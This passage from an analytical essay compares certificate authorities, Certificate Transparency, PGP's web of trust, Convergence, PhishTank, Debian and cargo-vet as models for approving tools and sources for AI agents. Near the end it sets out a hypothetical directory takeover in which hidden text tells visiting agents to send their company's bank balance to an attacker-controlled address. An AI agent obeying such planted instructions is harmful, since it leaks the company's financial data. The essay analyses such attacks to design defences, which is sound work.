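| Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 | February 2024 | September 2025 | About 18 months |
| eMudhra's weak keys | 30 April 2025 | 17 October 2026 | 535 days |

DigiNotar's false certificate was probably found soonest because attackers were using it on hundreds of thousands of connections. Users can't notice a false certificate that nobody uses. The table therefore shows how long people were exposed to a possible attack, and the longest exposure did not necessarily do the most harm. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported on 21 October that there was no evidence of anyone misusing eMudhra's keys.

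Revocation, by contrast, has become very fast for browsers. Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, without requiring users to restart it. Chrome blocked the keys on the same day, so every certificate that used them stopped working at once. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. In the earlier formula for losses, the time to detection *D* was 535 days for eMudhra's keys and the time to revocation *R* was about three hours for Firefox users, so faster revocation would have barely reduced the losses.

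### How Certificate Transparency works

DigiNotar's missing records showed that an authority can't be the only one keeping track of what it has signed. Certificate Transparency, which Google's engineers began developing after such failures, makes authorities publish their certificates in logs that other organizations run. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs.
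2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry within a fixed time, typically a day.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the finished certificate.
4. A browser that enforces the system rejects certificates that lack enough valid timestamps.
5. Independent monitors copy the new entries and look for domains whose owners have asked for alerts.
6. An owner who sees an unexpected certificate asks the authority to revoke it and browser makers to block it.

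The operator of a log could also cheat, for example by deleting an embarrassing entry. The log is therefore append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Detecting such changes relies on hashes, the short fingerprints that also identify approved programs.

Suppose a log contains four certificates, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The log's software computes a hash of each one, combines the hashes in pairs, and then combines the results:

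*h*(*AB*) = *H*(*h*(*A*), *h*(*B*))

*h*(*CD*) = *H*(*h*(*C*), *h*(*D*))

root hash = *H*(*h*(*AB*), *h*(*CD*))

Here *H* is the function that combines two hashes into a new one. The operator signs and publishes the root hash, which would change if any certificate changed.

The operator can prove that *C* is in the log by supplying only *h*(*D*) and *h*(*AB*). Anyone who has *C* can compute *h*(*C*), combine it with *h*(*D*) to get *h*(*CD*), combine that with *h*(*AB*), and check that the result matches the published root hash. This proof of inclusion needs about log₂ *n* hashes for a log with *n* certificates, so 30 are enough for a billion.

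A similar proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's, with nothing removed. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, but the versions would have different root hashes, and the operator would have signed both. Two monitors who compared them would have proof of the deception. When a user visits a site, browsers generally accept the timestamps and leave others to check the proofs afterward.

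### How far the logs have helped

If browsers had enforced Certificate Transparency in 2011, they would have rejected the false Google certificate unless it had been publicly logged. An entry on 10 July would have given Google 25 days to find it before the heavy use began on 4 August. Investigators would also have had complete copies of every logged certificate, regardless of what the intruders deleted at DigiNotar.

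Fina's certificates show what happens when nobody responds to a log entry. *Incident Report*, a message to a public mailing list, exposed the certificates by linking to their entries in the logs. One certificate covered 1.1.1.1 along with "test11.hr" and "test12.hr", which fits Fina's explanation. Cloudflare could have found the same entries from early 2024 onward, but it admitted that it had too many names to review by hand and had left alerts off for some of its domains because its monitoring produced so much noise.

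Detection time is therefore the time until an entry appears plus the time until someone recognizes it as wrong. Certificate Transparency cuts the first part to about a day. The second can still take a year and a half, even at a company whose business includes internet security. The packaging supplier might notice sooner, since a firm with one domain needs only a few certificates a year and could check each alert.

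Usually only the owner of a domain can tell whether a certificate for it is wrong, as attacks in autumn 2026 showed. Attackers took over the organizations that manage web addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed the address records for certain domains and then requested certificates for them. The certificate authorities checked who controlled the domains and got the answer the attackers had arranged. Google says in *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) that it has no reason to think the authorities did anything wrong.

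The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) counts twelve unauthorized certificates for Google and YouTube domains. Certificate logs helped Google find other victims, and CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* puts the total at 32. However, Mascellino's *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (2026) reports that Google may not have identified every affected domain. An attacker's certificate looks like any other in a log, and Google can't know which certificates every company in Ghana has ordered. Google therefore urged owners to monitor the logs for all their domains, including unused ones.

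The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but requiring certificates to be logged can limit where a false one works. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) notes that the logs contained no certificates from the eight weak intermediates. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari reject unlogged certificates, so attackers could not have used the keys against people using those browsers.

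Much other software does not check the logs, and it is unknown whether anyone attacked it. The download program curl and the programming tools Python, Node.js and Go all needed updates to remove the weak keys. Many agents use such tools to fetch pages and run connectors. If an invoice agent fetches the supplier's page with curl, it may accept a false certificate that Chrome would refuse because it checks the logs, and no user will see a warning.

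### Why it is hard to remove a large authority

Removing an authority also breaks the honest sites that use it. This caused delay even with DigiNotar, because Dutch government websites depended on it. At the government's request, Mozilla at first left one group of DigiNotar's certificates in place. The government then withdrew its assurance that they were safe, took over DigiNotar's systems and moved its own websites to other authorities.

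The dilemma is far greater for a large authority. According to Unmitigated Risk, the organization behind Let's Encrypt issues 46.5% of certificates and DigiCert issues 22.2%. If a browser maker suddenly stopped trusting either one, a large part of the web would stop loading or show warnings. People would learn to click through the warnings, as many Chrome users did when harmless faults often triggered them.

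Removing a larger authority causes more disruption, but the danger an authority poses doesn't grow with its size in the same way, since even the smallest can vouch for any site. A root store could therefore make its users safer with little disruption by dropping authorities that hardly anyone uses. Microsoft gained almost nothing from accepting Fina's 201 certificates. But a store with fewer authorities depends more on those that remain, which makes each of them harder to remove, and an authority that knows this has less reason to fear removal.

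Browser makers deal with the problem by phasing authorities out. Google took more than a year to finish removing trust in Symantec's old certificates, in October 2018. For Entrust, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set a cutoff in November 2024. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates with later timestamps but accept older ones until they expired. Customers could get a last certificate from Entrust just before the cutoff, which gave them more time to find another authority. Under the 398-day limit then in force, the last of these would have expired in December 2025. Chrome also let administrators simulate the change to find out what would break.

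The cutoff uses timestamps from the transparency logs because the authority writes the issue date on a certificate and could falsify it. The logs were built to detect false certificates, but they also made it easier to withdraw trust gradually.

Phasing out trust suits an authority that has been careless, since most of its existing certificates are probably genuine, but it would be dangerous if someone had stolen the authority's keys. Google used both immediate blocking and phasing with eMudhra. It blocked the eight weak keys at once and soon removed the root above them. For eMudhra's other root, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would keep accepting certificates logged by 16 November 2026 and reject later ones. It said eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled keys.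 A company that still needs the root can set Chrome to trust it on the company's own computers, so the central decision is a default that local administrators can override.

Mozilla removed one eMudhra root completely from the list that other programs copy, because many of those programs can't block individual intermediates. Jackson warned that this would make some servers unavailable to those programs' users until the servers got new certificates. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), Mozilla linked the case to reports that two Indian government websites would not load.

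Entrust replied in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024) that it was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision and was committed to improving. A cutoff gives an authority no chance to prove that commitment before it loses its customers. But waiting for proof would leave users relying on an organization that had been making mistakes for four years.

### When different schemes share the same mathematics

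On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards the US government has adopted to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

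They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so their statement doesn't support any conclusions about web certificates. It does point to a kind of failure that has little to do with who decides what to trust. A certificate authority, a PGP user and a trading partner who endorses a connector may all sign with the same algorithm. If someone learned to forge signatures made with it, requiring three endorsements instead of one would add no protection, because the forger could produce all three. Convergence, a 2011 project that let users choose their own observers to check certificates, would be vulnerable too if those observers signed their answers with that algorithm.

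A centralized scheme would probably recover faster than a decentralized one. The operators of the four main root stores could set a date after which their browsers accept only certificates that use a safer algorithm. In a web of trust, each participant would have to make a new key and ask others to sign it. Many people would neglect to do this, and nobody could require them to.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

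A company that keeps its own short allow-list avoids the basic weakness of web certificates, because only its administrator can add entries. The weakness returns when an agent accepts connectors from any of several registries. If there are four, each with a 2% chance per year of listing a fake copy of the manufacturer's accounting connector, the chance that at least one lists it in a given year is 7.8%. As with certificates, choosing the main registry carefully doesn't help if the agent would also accept the fake from the worst of the four.

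The company can reduce this risk by limiting what each approver may approve. It could accept accounting connectors only from one registry and design tools only from another. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar only for .nl addresses, the intruders could not have used its signature to impersonate google.com.

A heavily used registry would probably be hard to drop too. A company could drop a little-used registry in an afternoon, but if half of its agents' tools came from one registry, dropping it would stop a lot of work. The company could prepare by keeping a list of alternative tools and testing what would break, as Google let administrators do with Entrust. eMudhra's case also suggests that a registry's emergency block will protect only agents whose software receives it. A company that copies a registry's list into its own system has to update the copy as well.

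The comparison fails because a certificate and an allow-list entry approve different things. A certificate shows that a website belongs to whoever controls its domain, not that this person is honest. A fraudster who registers a domain resembling the packaging supplier's can get a valid certificate for it. Similarly, a malicious SolarWinds update carried the company's genuine signature, though no certificate authority had failed. An administrator who puts a source on an agent's allow-list is usually making a broader judgment, that the agent can safely read the source, act on it or send it data.

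This difference limits what public logs could do for agents. A certificate is false if the domain's owner didn't request it, and the owner has a reason to watch for that. A registry could log every version of every connector in the same way. The maker of the accounting connector would then see any version it hadn't published, and monitors could notice if some customers received a different version from everyone else. But if the maker itself adds code that copies invoices to an outside address, the log will show a properly published update. Somebody would have to read the code and decide whether it was harmful, and automated scanners often give conflicting results on that question.

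The record of certificate authorities is therefore most relevant to attacks in which someone impersonates a trusted maker or takes over its account, and much less relevant to makers who behave badly under their own names. Registries could find out how common each kind is by publishing a short history of every harmful entry they remove, covering who approved it, whether the named maker had really published it, who noticed the problem, and when the last agent stopped using it. If most harmful entries came from their named makers, the comparison with certificate authorities would be of little use, and registries should focus on examining behaviour.

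We could use the same histories to test whether weak approvers cause most of the harm. If the comparison holds, we would expect little-used registries and lightly checked publishers to account for a larger share of harmful entries than of installations. We would also expect registries to take longer to remove popular connectors than obscure ones with equally serious faults.

An experiment could measure the value of a log. With permission from a registry and the connector makers' management, researchers would add harmless, unauthorized versions of 200 connectors to a public log, but nobody could install them. Half of the makers' security teams, chosen at random, would receive automatic alerts, and the rest would have to check the log themselves. Researchers would record how many teams in each group reported the false version and how quickly. The test should run for several months and include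 many alerts about genuine updates, because Cloudflare had access to the logs and still missed twelve certificates amid the noise.

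## How webs of trust and crowd judgments fared in practice

Far fewer people have used webs of trust and crowd ratings than depend on certificate authorities, so some of these schemes failed before attackers had much reason to test them. The cause of failure matters for agents, because a scheme that let impostors in has a suspect design, while one that people found too hard to use or never adopted might still succeed as a better product.

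### PGP was too hard for most people

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar reported a 1999 test in which people had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0. According to Kafura's course slides, *Usability Studies* (2009), twelve people who knew email but not security had to send confidential plans for a political campaign to five colleagues. Only four succeeded, and three sent the secret unencrypted. With so few participants, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

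Whitten and Tygar blamed the program's interface. According to Sheng and colleagues, who later repeated the test, Simson Garfinkel thought the problem was PGP's way of certifying keys. Garfinkel and Robert Miller ran a version of the test with 43 newcomers, using software that stored each sender's key and coloured messages by whether the key was familiar. People became better at spotting impostors, but attackers who wrote from a new address still fooled many of them. Such software could warn the accounts clerk that the packaging supplier's key had changed. It could do little to help her check the label printer's first invoice, which is the kind of case a web of trust is meant to handle.

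In 2015, researchers asked ten pairs of people to exchange encrypted email using Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that runs in the browser, and one pair succeeded. BuzzFeed News reports that only one of the other nine pairs managed to exchange public keys, and that one participant would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead.

These are usability failures. Most participants got stuck before they had to decide whose vouching to accept, so the tests show little about whether a web of trust gives good answers to people who can use it.

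### A small core of connected keys

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, measured how useful the web was to people already using it. They copied the public key servers' records as of December 2009 and looked for the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other.

| Keys on the public servers | Number | Share of all keys |
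|---|---|---|
| All keys | 2,725,504 | 100% |
| Valid keys that had given or received a signature | 325,410 | 11.9% |
| Keys in the largest mutually reachable group | 44,952 | 1.6% |

Excluding expired and revoked keys, the core's share rises to about 2%. Signature chains also led from the core to another 92,000 keys outside it, so members of the core could check those too. Most other key owners could verify almost nobody.

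Even inside the core, the average chain between two keys had about six steps, one more than GnuPG allows by default. Three-quarters of the keys could reach at most 30,500 others within five steps. Most keys in the core had only one or two signatures, so they could not qualify through three marginally trusted signers and needed a fully trusted one. The number of keys a user could actually validate must be lower still, because a chain counts only if the user trusts the people along it, and Ulrich and colleagues could not see those private settings.

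The core grew for two decades, from 3,100 keys in the mid-1990s (bcn.boulder.co.us, *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*) to a peak of about 62,000 in early 2018. That is enough for a community of enthusiasts but far too few for a company that wants to check any supplier that writes to it.

The web was harder to break up than to join. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the 240 best-connected keys from their copy, about 40,000 keys remained mutually reachable. Removing the keys of three organizations that acted as certificate authorities left 42,455. They also thought it unlikely that an attacker could fool people with many false identities, because each user would have to manually mark the false signers as trusted.

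But they advised newcomers to get a signature from one of those three organizations, because that one signature would connect them to the whole core. The organizations acted as central approvers that made the decentralized web more useful, though it could work without them.

### The attack on the key servers

PGP's web of trust withstood the loss of keys much better than the addition of junk. PGP users find each other's keys through key servers, which work like telephone directories. Hansen (2019), who maintained GnuPG's FAQ, explains that in the early 1990s the designers feared governments would force operators to replace people's keys, so they built servers that could add information but never delete it. The servers regularly compared records, so if one operator removed an entry, the other servers would restore it. Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key, and the servers could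 not delete it.

In the last week of June 2019, someone attached nearly 150,000 false signatures to Hansen's key and about 55,000 to Daniel Kahn Gillmor's. GnuPG nearly froze when processing either key. Gillmor found in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that checking his signature on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, instead of less than one. In most cases GnuPG could no longer import his key from the servers, so users would not have received a revocation notice if he had revoked it.

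The attack's false signatures stopped people from using genuine keys and from learning that a key was no longer safe, which was a security failure in distribution and revocation. PGP's voting rule still worked. The signatures did not make any impostor's key valid, because nobody had chosen to trust the signers.

Developers had known about the weakness for more than a decade, and over a year before the attack someone had attached about 5,000 false signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer. But no single operator could fix the weakness. Gallagher (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, pointed out that every server would have to block the same uploads, because any server that accepted them would pass them on to the rest. Hansen adds that nobody felt qualified to overhaul the servers' software, and nobody could have made the operators install a new version.

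The people who controlled GnuPG, the program most users ran, provided the remedy. On 9 July, Koch (2019) announced in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* that GnuPG would by default ignore other people's signatures on keys from the servers. Koch acknowledged in a note on the change that this made the servers unusable for building a web of trust. The next day, Schwartz (2019) complained that the release broke pacman, which installs software on Arch Linux. Protecting users had taken about two weeks, compared with hours for eMudhra's weak keys, and the fix disabled the feature that had made the web possible.

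A newer server, keys.openpgp.org, publishes someone else's signature on a key only if the key's owner approves it. One team runs the server and has no plans to let just anyone join. Owner approval stops the flooding, but it would work badly for agent tools, because the maker of a malicious connector would never approve a warning about it. To carry warnings as well as endorsements, a registry could let reviewers publish them in their own files, so that nobody has to load a stranger's opinions.

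### Convergence and trust agility

PGP users had to build their own network of vouchers. Convergence, a 2011 browser extension, would have spared them that work while still letting them choose whom to trust. Its creator, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, had explained the reasoning that April in *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity* (2011), which rejects the idea that the web's main problem was having too many certificate authorities, about 650 organizations by one count. When there was only one, it could charge what it liked and do as it pleased.

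Marlinspike argues that the certificate authority system lacked "trust agility", the ability of each user, rather than each website's owner, to decide whom to trust and to revise that decision at any time. Comodo, a large certificate authority, shows why he thought this mattered. An intruder obtained nine false certificates from it in March 2011. In an interview with Espiner (2012), Marlinspike estimated that Comodo had issued between a fifth and a quarter of the web's certificates. Like today's largest authorities, it was too widely used for a browser to drop, so it had little reason to improve.

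Convergence replaced the authorities with notaries, independent servers that users could add or remove with a click. Willis (2011), in *Convergence*, explains how it checked a site:

1. The browser received the site's certificate as usual.
2. It sent encrypted questions to several notaries through another notary that acted as a relay. The relay knew who was asking but not about which site, and the others knew the site but not who was asking.
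3. Each notary typically connected to the site from its own location and reported which certificate it received.
4. The browser accepted the site if enough notaries agreed. The user set how many were enough.

If an attacker controls the clerk's office network and shows her a false certificate for the packaging supplier's site, notaries elsewhere would still receive the real one, and the browser would refuse the connection. This method would probably have exposed the false Google certificate used in Iran, because notaries abroad would have received a different one. It works less well if the attacker is close to the website. When attackers changed the address records of Ghanaian domains in 2026, the new records might also have sent notaries around the world to the attackers' computers, where they would all have received the same false certificate.

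Browser makers rejected Convergence for other reasons. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, argued in ImperialViolet's *Why not Convergence?* (2011) that 99.99% of Chrome's users would never change the default notaries. Google would then have to run the notaries itself, since Chrome would stop working if they failed. Every user's browser would depend on Google to check certificates, which he considered an unacceptable loss of privacy. He also saw no good way to handle a company's internal servers, which outside notaries can't reach, or the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, which block all other connections until the user signs in.

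Marlinspike agreed with Langley that most people would keep the defaults and leave the choice to their browser, but they disagreed about whether trust agility would then be worth having. Langley's argument overlooks that a browser maker could have dropped a default notary without breaking any websites, as long as enough others remained, whereas dropping Comodo would have broken millions of connections. But users would have depended on a service that had to respond every time they visited a new site.

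In *Convergence* (2014), a mailing list discussion, Daniel Veditz of Mozilla asked who would run the notaries, who would pay for them and what their motives would be. Mozilla and Google were by then working on other remedies, including Certificate Transparency. Another participant, Phillip Hallam-Baker, thought Certificate Transparency's logs had dealt with the main case for Convergence but not with its real goal, which was to let users choose their authorities. According to an account quoted in F5's *Convergence Replacement Throwdown*, a change in Firefox permanently broke the extension, and the operators eventually shut down their servers.

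The notary system failed because few people adopted it, though it also had some technical gaps that might have proved serious. Willis counted only about 40 listed notaries, and too few people used them to show how well they would have resisted bribery, intrusion or collusion.

The idea may suit agent tools better than websites. A company's software can check endorsements once, when someone installs a connector, instead of at every connection, and an administrator can choose the reviewers for everyone. If three out of five reviewers have endorsed each connector and the company requires two endorsements, it can drop any one reviewer immediately and every connector will still qualify.

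### What happened when a crowd voted

PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites (fake websites that steal passwords), relied on volunteers to report addresses and vote on each other's reports, and anyone could register. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (2008), studied about 200,000 reports from February to September 2007 and compared four weeks of them with the list of a company whose employees judged reports.

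PhishTank and the company listed similar numbers of ordinary phishing sites, 8,296 and 8,730 without duplicates, but only 5,711 sites were on both lists. Each list missed about a quarter of the combined total. PhishTank's crowd did worse against one professional gang that used thousands of addresses on throwaway domains, finding 586 of the gang's domains while the company found 1,003.

The two lists differed most in speed. For sites on both lists, PhishTank received the report 11 minutes earlier on average. The company confirmed a site about eight seconds after receiving it, probably because the same employee did both jobs. PhishTank's voters took about 16 hours longer. At the rate of €4,200 a day given earlier, a 16-hour delay would cost €2,800 per affected agent.

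Confirmed judgments were mostly accurate. Moore and Clayton found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed, 12 of which had been unanimous. Thirty-nine of the 42 had labelled legitimate sites, including the main eBay site, or other kinds of scam as phishing. The true number of errors could be higher, since these were only the ones that somebody disputed, and the company's list didn't include rejected reports for comparison.

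A few people did most of the work on PhishTank. Of its 3,798 participants, 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. Experienced submitters also did better, with voters rejecting 1.2% of reports from the most active submitters, compared with 44% from people who submitted only one. PhishTank therefore depended on an informal central staff, though anyone could join.

People who often disagreed with others voted on the same reports nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. Moore and Clayton thought shared mistakes were a likelier explanation than conspiracy. Either explanation weakens the case for relying on many judges. In the earlier example of three endorsements from ten trading partners, a fraudster gets in 1.2% of the time if each partner independently errs 5% of the time. But the partners' mistakes would overlap if one fraudster in 20 were so plausible that each partner had a 50% chance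 of endorsing him, and a 2.6% chance of endorsing each of the other 19. Each partner would still err 5% of the time on average, but a fraudster's chance of getting three endorsements would rise to 4.9%, barely below the 5% chance of fooling a single partner.

Attackers could also earn a good reputation with little effort. Since 97% of the verified reports really were phishing, a program that always voted "phishing" would nearly always agree with the outcome. Excluding everyone with more than 5% invalid reports would have removed 44% of submitters, many of them well-meaning. Moore and Clayton suggested that PhishTank might have to rely on its moderators alone during an attack. Their warning was about the design, since they did not observe any vote-rigging.

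A marketplace for agent skills would have the same weakness. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, as the verdicts on ClawHub suggest, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.7% of the time. Operators could assess reviewers more accurately by mixing in skills whose faults they already know.

*Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2011) gives a more favourable result. The study covered a website-rating service called Web of Trust. A few heavy users dominated this service too, but it identified more bad domains than three automated services did. Its users also reported scams and illegal pharmacies, which the automated services did not evaluate. The two studies are compatible, because a crowd can notice kinds of harm that automated services miss and still be slower than paid staff at a job the staff already do.

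Unlike PhishTank, GitHub offers evidence of manipulation. He, Yang and colleagues, in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that gave stars in suspicious patterns. The fake stars surged in 2024, and most of them promoted short-lived projects that spread malware or phishing. For other projects, fake stars attracted genuine attention for less than two months and then became a liability. That is still long enough for an attacker who needs one agent to install a connector once. GitHub's star count is the simplest kind of rating, with an equal vote for every account, so its failure doesn't show that schemes such as EigenTrust or PGP's rule would have failed in the same way.

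### Schemes that lasted

Debian, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, has relied on PGP signatures for decades. About a thousand developers can upload software, and Debian's systems accept a package only if it is signed with a key in the project's keyring. An applicant normally has to have their key signed by existing developers, usually after meeting them in person. A small team of keyring maintainers then adds the key.

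Debian uses a web of trust to decide who joins and a central list of keys, the keyring, to enforce the decision. Its members wanted the web to be well connected. Debian's *Are you strongly connected?* (2003) measured the keyring just before a big key-signing session at the project's conference. Its author hoped for a chain of signatures between every two keys but conceded that this was probably impossible. A 2010 analysis by Debian still listed members with no connection to the wider web. These gaps did little harm because the upload system only checks whether a key is in the keyring.

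The central list also lets its maintainers set a deadline for replacing old cryptography, which nobody could have done for PGP's worldwide web of trust. At the start of 2015, they removed keys that were too short to remain safe, and the owners had to get new ones signed before they could upload again.

A key in Debian's keyring identifies who uploaded a package but, like a certificate, doesn't show that the software is harmless. In 2024, a contributor to the compression program xz hid a backdoor in it after spending years gaining its maintainer's trust. A Debian developer packaged the new release in good faith, and it reached Debian's development versions before an engineer noticed slow logins and discovered the backdoor.

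Cargo-vet, a tool that Mozilla released in 2022, lets organizations share judgments about the code itself. Rust programs often use hundreds of packages written by strangers. Each organization that uses cargo-vet keeps a file listing the exact package versions its people have reviewed and the standard they applied, such as "safe to deploy". It can also import the published files of other organizations it chooses, and Mozilla and Google publish theirs. If a package has neither a suitable review nor an explicit exemption, cargo-vet's check fails.

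Two features address problems in older schemes. Reviewers can record that a version is bad, so warnings spread along with endorsements. Imports also go only one step, so if the manufacturer imports Mozilla's reviews, it doesn't automatically get the reviews that Mozilla imports from others. The developers chose this limit to keep trust relationships direct and easy to understand. It rules out the long chains that let PGP users verify strangers, but it also prevents errors from accumulating along such chains.

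Sharing reviews through cargo-vet saves work, but one careless review can affect everyone who relies on it, as with a central reviewer. An organization can also begin by exempting every package it already uses, which makes cargo-vet easy to adopt but leaves those packages unreviewed. The tool's continued use shows that organizations will share reviews, but it doesn't show whether those reviews catch malicious code.

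### Why they lasted

Practitioners tend to attribute the success of webs of trust to close communities. In the mailing list message *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org*, Linux Foundation administrator Ryabitsev (2019) quotes another user's view that webs of trust generally work only in tight communities whose members can verify one another's keys. When the key servers came under attack, Ryabitsev doubted that Linux kernel developers would be disrupted, because he didn't think they refreshed their keys from those servers. Hansen was more worried about people with less technical skill.

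A web of trust can also survive with a central administrator and no close community. Hansen (2026), in *Questions about web of trust, new keys*, writes that its most common use is probably a business that signs all its employees' keys with a company key. Each employee's software then accepts coworkers' keys automatically, which makes the company a private certificate authority that uses PGP's mathematics.

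| Scheme | Small membership | Common purpose | Someone who can remove an entry | Check is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP's worldwide web | No | No | No | No |
| PhishTank | No | Yes | Yes, the moderators | No |
| Company key authority | Depends on the company | Yes | Yes | If the company requires it |
| Debian's keyring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cargo-vet | Few publishers | Yes | Yes, in each organization | Yes |

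Small membership is the weakest of these explanations, since a company authority can serve thousands of people who have never met. A common purpose helps because it gives members something specific to vouch for, but PhishTank had one and still relied heavily on its moderators. In all the schemes that lasted, someone can remove an entry, though not necessarily the same person for everyone. In cargo-vet, for example, each organization controls its own file and imports.

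Compulsory checks may matter just as much. Debian developers can't upload a package without signing it, whereas someone who can't work PGP can send an ordinary email instead. Where signing is compulsory, the usability problems that drove people away from PGP would hold up work until someone fixed them. Because there are so few cases, and Debian has all four features, it isn't possible to tell how much each one contributes.

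### A fair test on agent tools

A test should measure security and adoption separately, because a scheme can do well on one and badly on the other. The overall protection is roughly

share of bad tools stopped = *u* × *c*,

where *u* is the share of installations that go through the scheme and *c* is the share of bad tools it stops among those. With invented figures, a web of trust that stops 95% of bad tools but covers only 20% of installations stops 19% overall. A central list that stops 60% and covers 90% stops 54%. Testing only the enthusiasts who finish setting up the web of trust would make it look far better than the list.

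Researchers could randomly assign companies to use a central reviewer, shared reviews from partners the companies choose, or open ratings. All the companies would choose from the same catalogue of connectors and skills, which would include harmless imitations of malicious ones. Some imitations should behave well for months and then change in an update, as an attacker building a reputation would. Every company would count in the results for its assigned group, even if it abandoned the scheme in the first week.

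For each group, the researchers would record how many imitations got in, how many agents each one reached, how soon somebody reported it and when the last agent stopped using it. They would also count the legitimate tools that people had to wait for or do without, and the hours spent on reviews. A hired team with a fixed budget should try to buy or earn good ratings for a bad tool, to test whether the scheme works when people cheat. The researchers should also repeat the analysis without the judgments of the busiest 1% of reviewers. If the scheme then performs much worse, it depends on a small central staff and should be compared with a central reviewer on cost and speed. If shared reviews still stop more imitations than the central reviewer does, that would be better evidence for using many judges than PGP or PhishTank supplied.

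## One compromise under each arrangement, and ways to combine them

Suppose the invoice agent checks suppliers in an online business directory that thousands of companies have approved. The directory lists each firm's registered address, phone number and bank account. Intruders take over the site and replace the packaging supplier's account and phone number with their own. They also add hidden text that tells each visiting agent to find its company's bank balance and add it to the end of a web address on the directory's domain.

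The directory's owner is responsible for its security, so no way of choosing sources would have kept the intruders out. The arrangements differ in what the intruders can do next.

### The same takeover under four arrangements

With a central list, the gateway passes every request to the directory, including any that carries a bank balance, because the domain is on the list. The takeover reaches every agent that uses the list. The gateway's log records the odd web addresses, but nobody has a reason to search it until the real supplier asks for its money ten days later. From then on, central control helps because the administrator can see in the log which agents visited the site and can cut them all off within an hour or two by deleting one entry.

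Deleting the entry doesn't remove what the agents have already copied. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can go on acting on false information in its memory long after the original source is gone. Software registries have a similar problem. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious packages for the programming language Go often stayed available from a public proxy that keeps copies after they disappeared from GitHub. At least 1,577 malicious packages had reached the proxy before their source vanished.

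If users decide, the takeover affects only the clerks who chose this directory. Clerks who approved it permanently see no prompt, and those who get a prompt at each visit see the familiar name. Someone who knows the packaging supplier well might spot the new phone number. But the company has no shared log, and each clerk has to withdraw their approval separately.

In a reputation system, intruders who take over a directory keep the score it earned through honest service. If a company has had 200 good experiences with the directory and then ten bad ones, EigenTrust still counts a balance of 190 in the directory's favour. Of these arrangements, a reputation system might still detect the takeover soonest if it lets its thousands of users send warnings.

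Under capabilities, the company can require account numbers to come from its own records, so the false account has no effect. Designs such as CaMeL and IntentCap also keep the hidden text from adding a request that carries the balance. But if a clerk calls the false phone number to check a change of bank details, she will still reach the intruders, who will confirm the change. If the author of the payment policy had named the directory as a reliable source of account numbers, the agent would pay the intruders with full authorization.

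The entries below follow from how each arrangement works. They are not measurements.

| Arrangement | Likelihood of serious harm after the takeover | Spread | Time to detection | Time to revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central list | High | Every agent that uses the list | Days, unless someone watches the logs | Hours, apart from saved copies |
| User choice | High for users who approved the site | Only those users | Depends on one alert user | Days or weeks, one user at a time |
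| Reputation system | High while the old score lasts | Every agent that relies on the score | Possibly the shortest, if users can send warnings | Until enough ratings change |
| Capabilities | Low for theft and payments, high for false facts | Tasks that use the directory's facts | Possibly long for false facts | Permissions expire with the task, but the next task renews them |

### One shared list or a thousand separate ones

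A small model shows how a shared list concentrates failures. It is illustrative, and all its probabilities are invented. Suppose 1,000 organizations use one list, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of compromising it and, through it, all of them. The expected number of compromised organizations is

1,000 × 0.005 = 5 a year.

If each organization keeps its own list, with a 3% chance of compromise, the expected number is

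1,000 × 0.03 = 30 a year.

The shared list does six times better on average, but that average combines 199 years with no failures for every year in which all 1,000 organizations fail together. If the separate lists fail independently, the chance of all 1,000 failing in one year is 0.03¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even the chance of 60 failing is less than one in a million.

An organization that joins the shared list cuts its own risk from 3% to 0.5%. It has little reason to care whether 999 others would fail in the same week, though that matters a great deal to their banks, insurers and investigators. Organizations acting sensibly in their own interest could therefore concentrate risk more than is good for everyone collectively.

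The shared list remains better on average only while its yearly chance of compromise stays below 3%. That chance may well rise as more organizations join, because a more valuable target attracts more skilled attackers.

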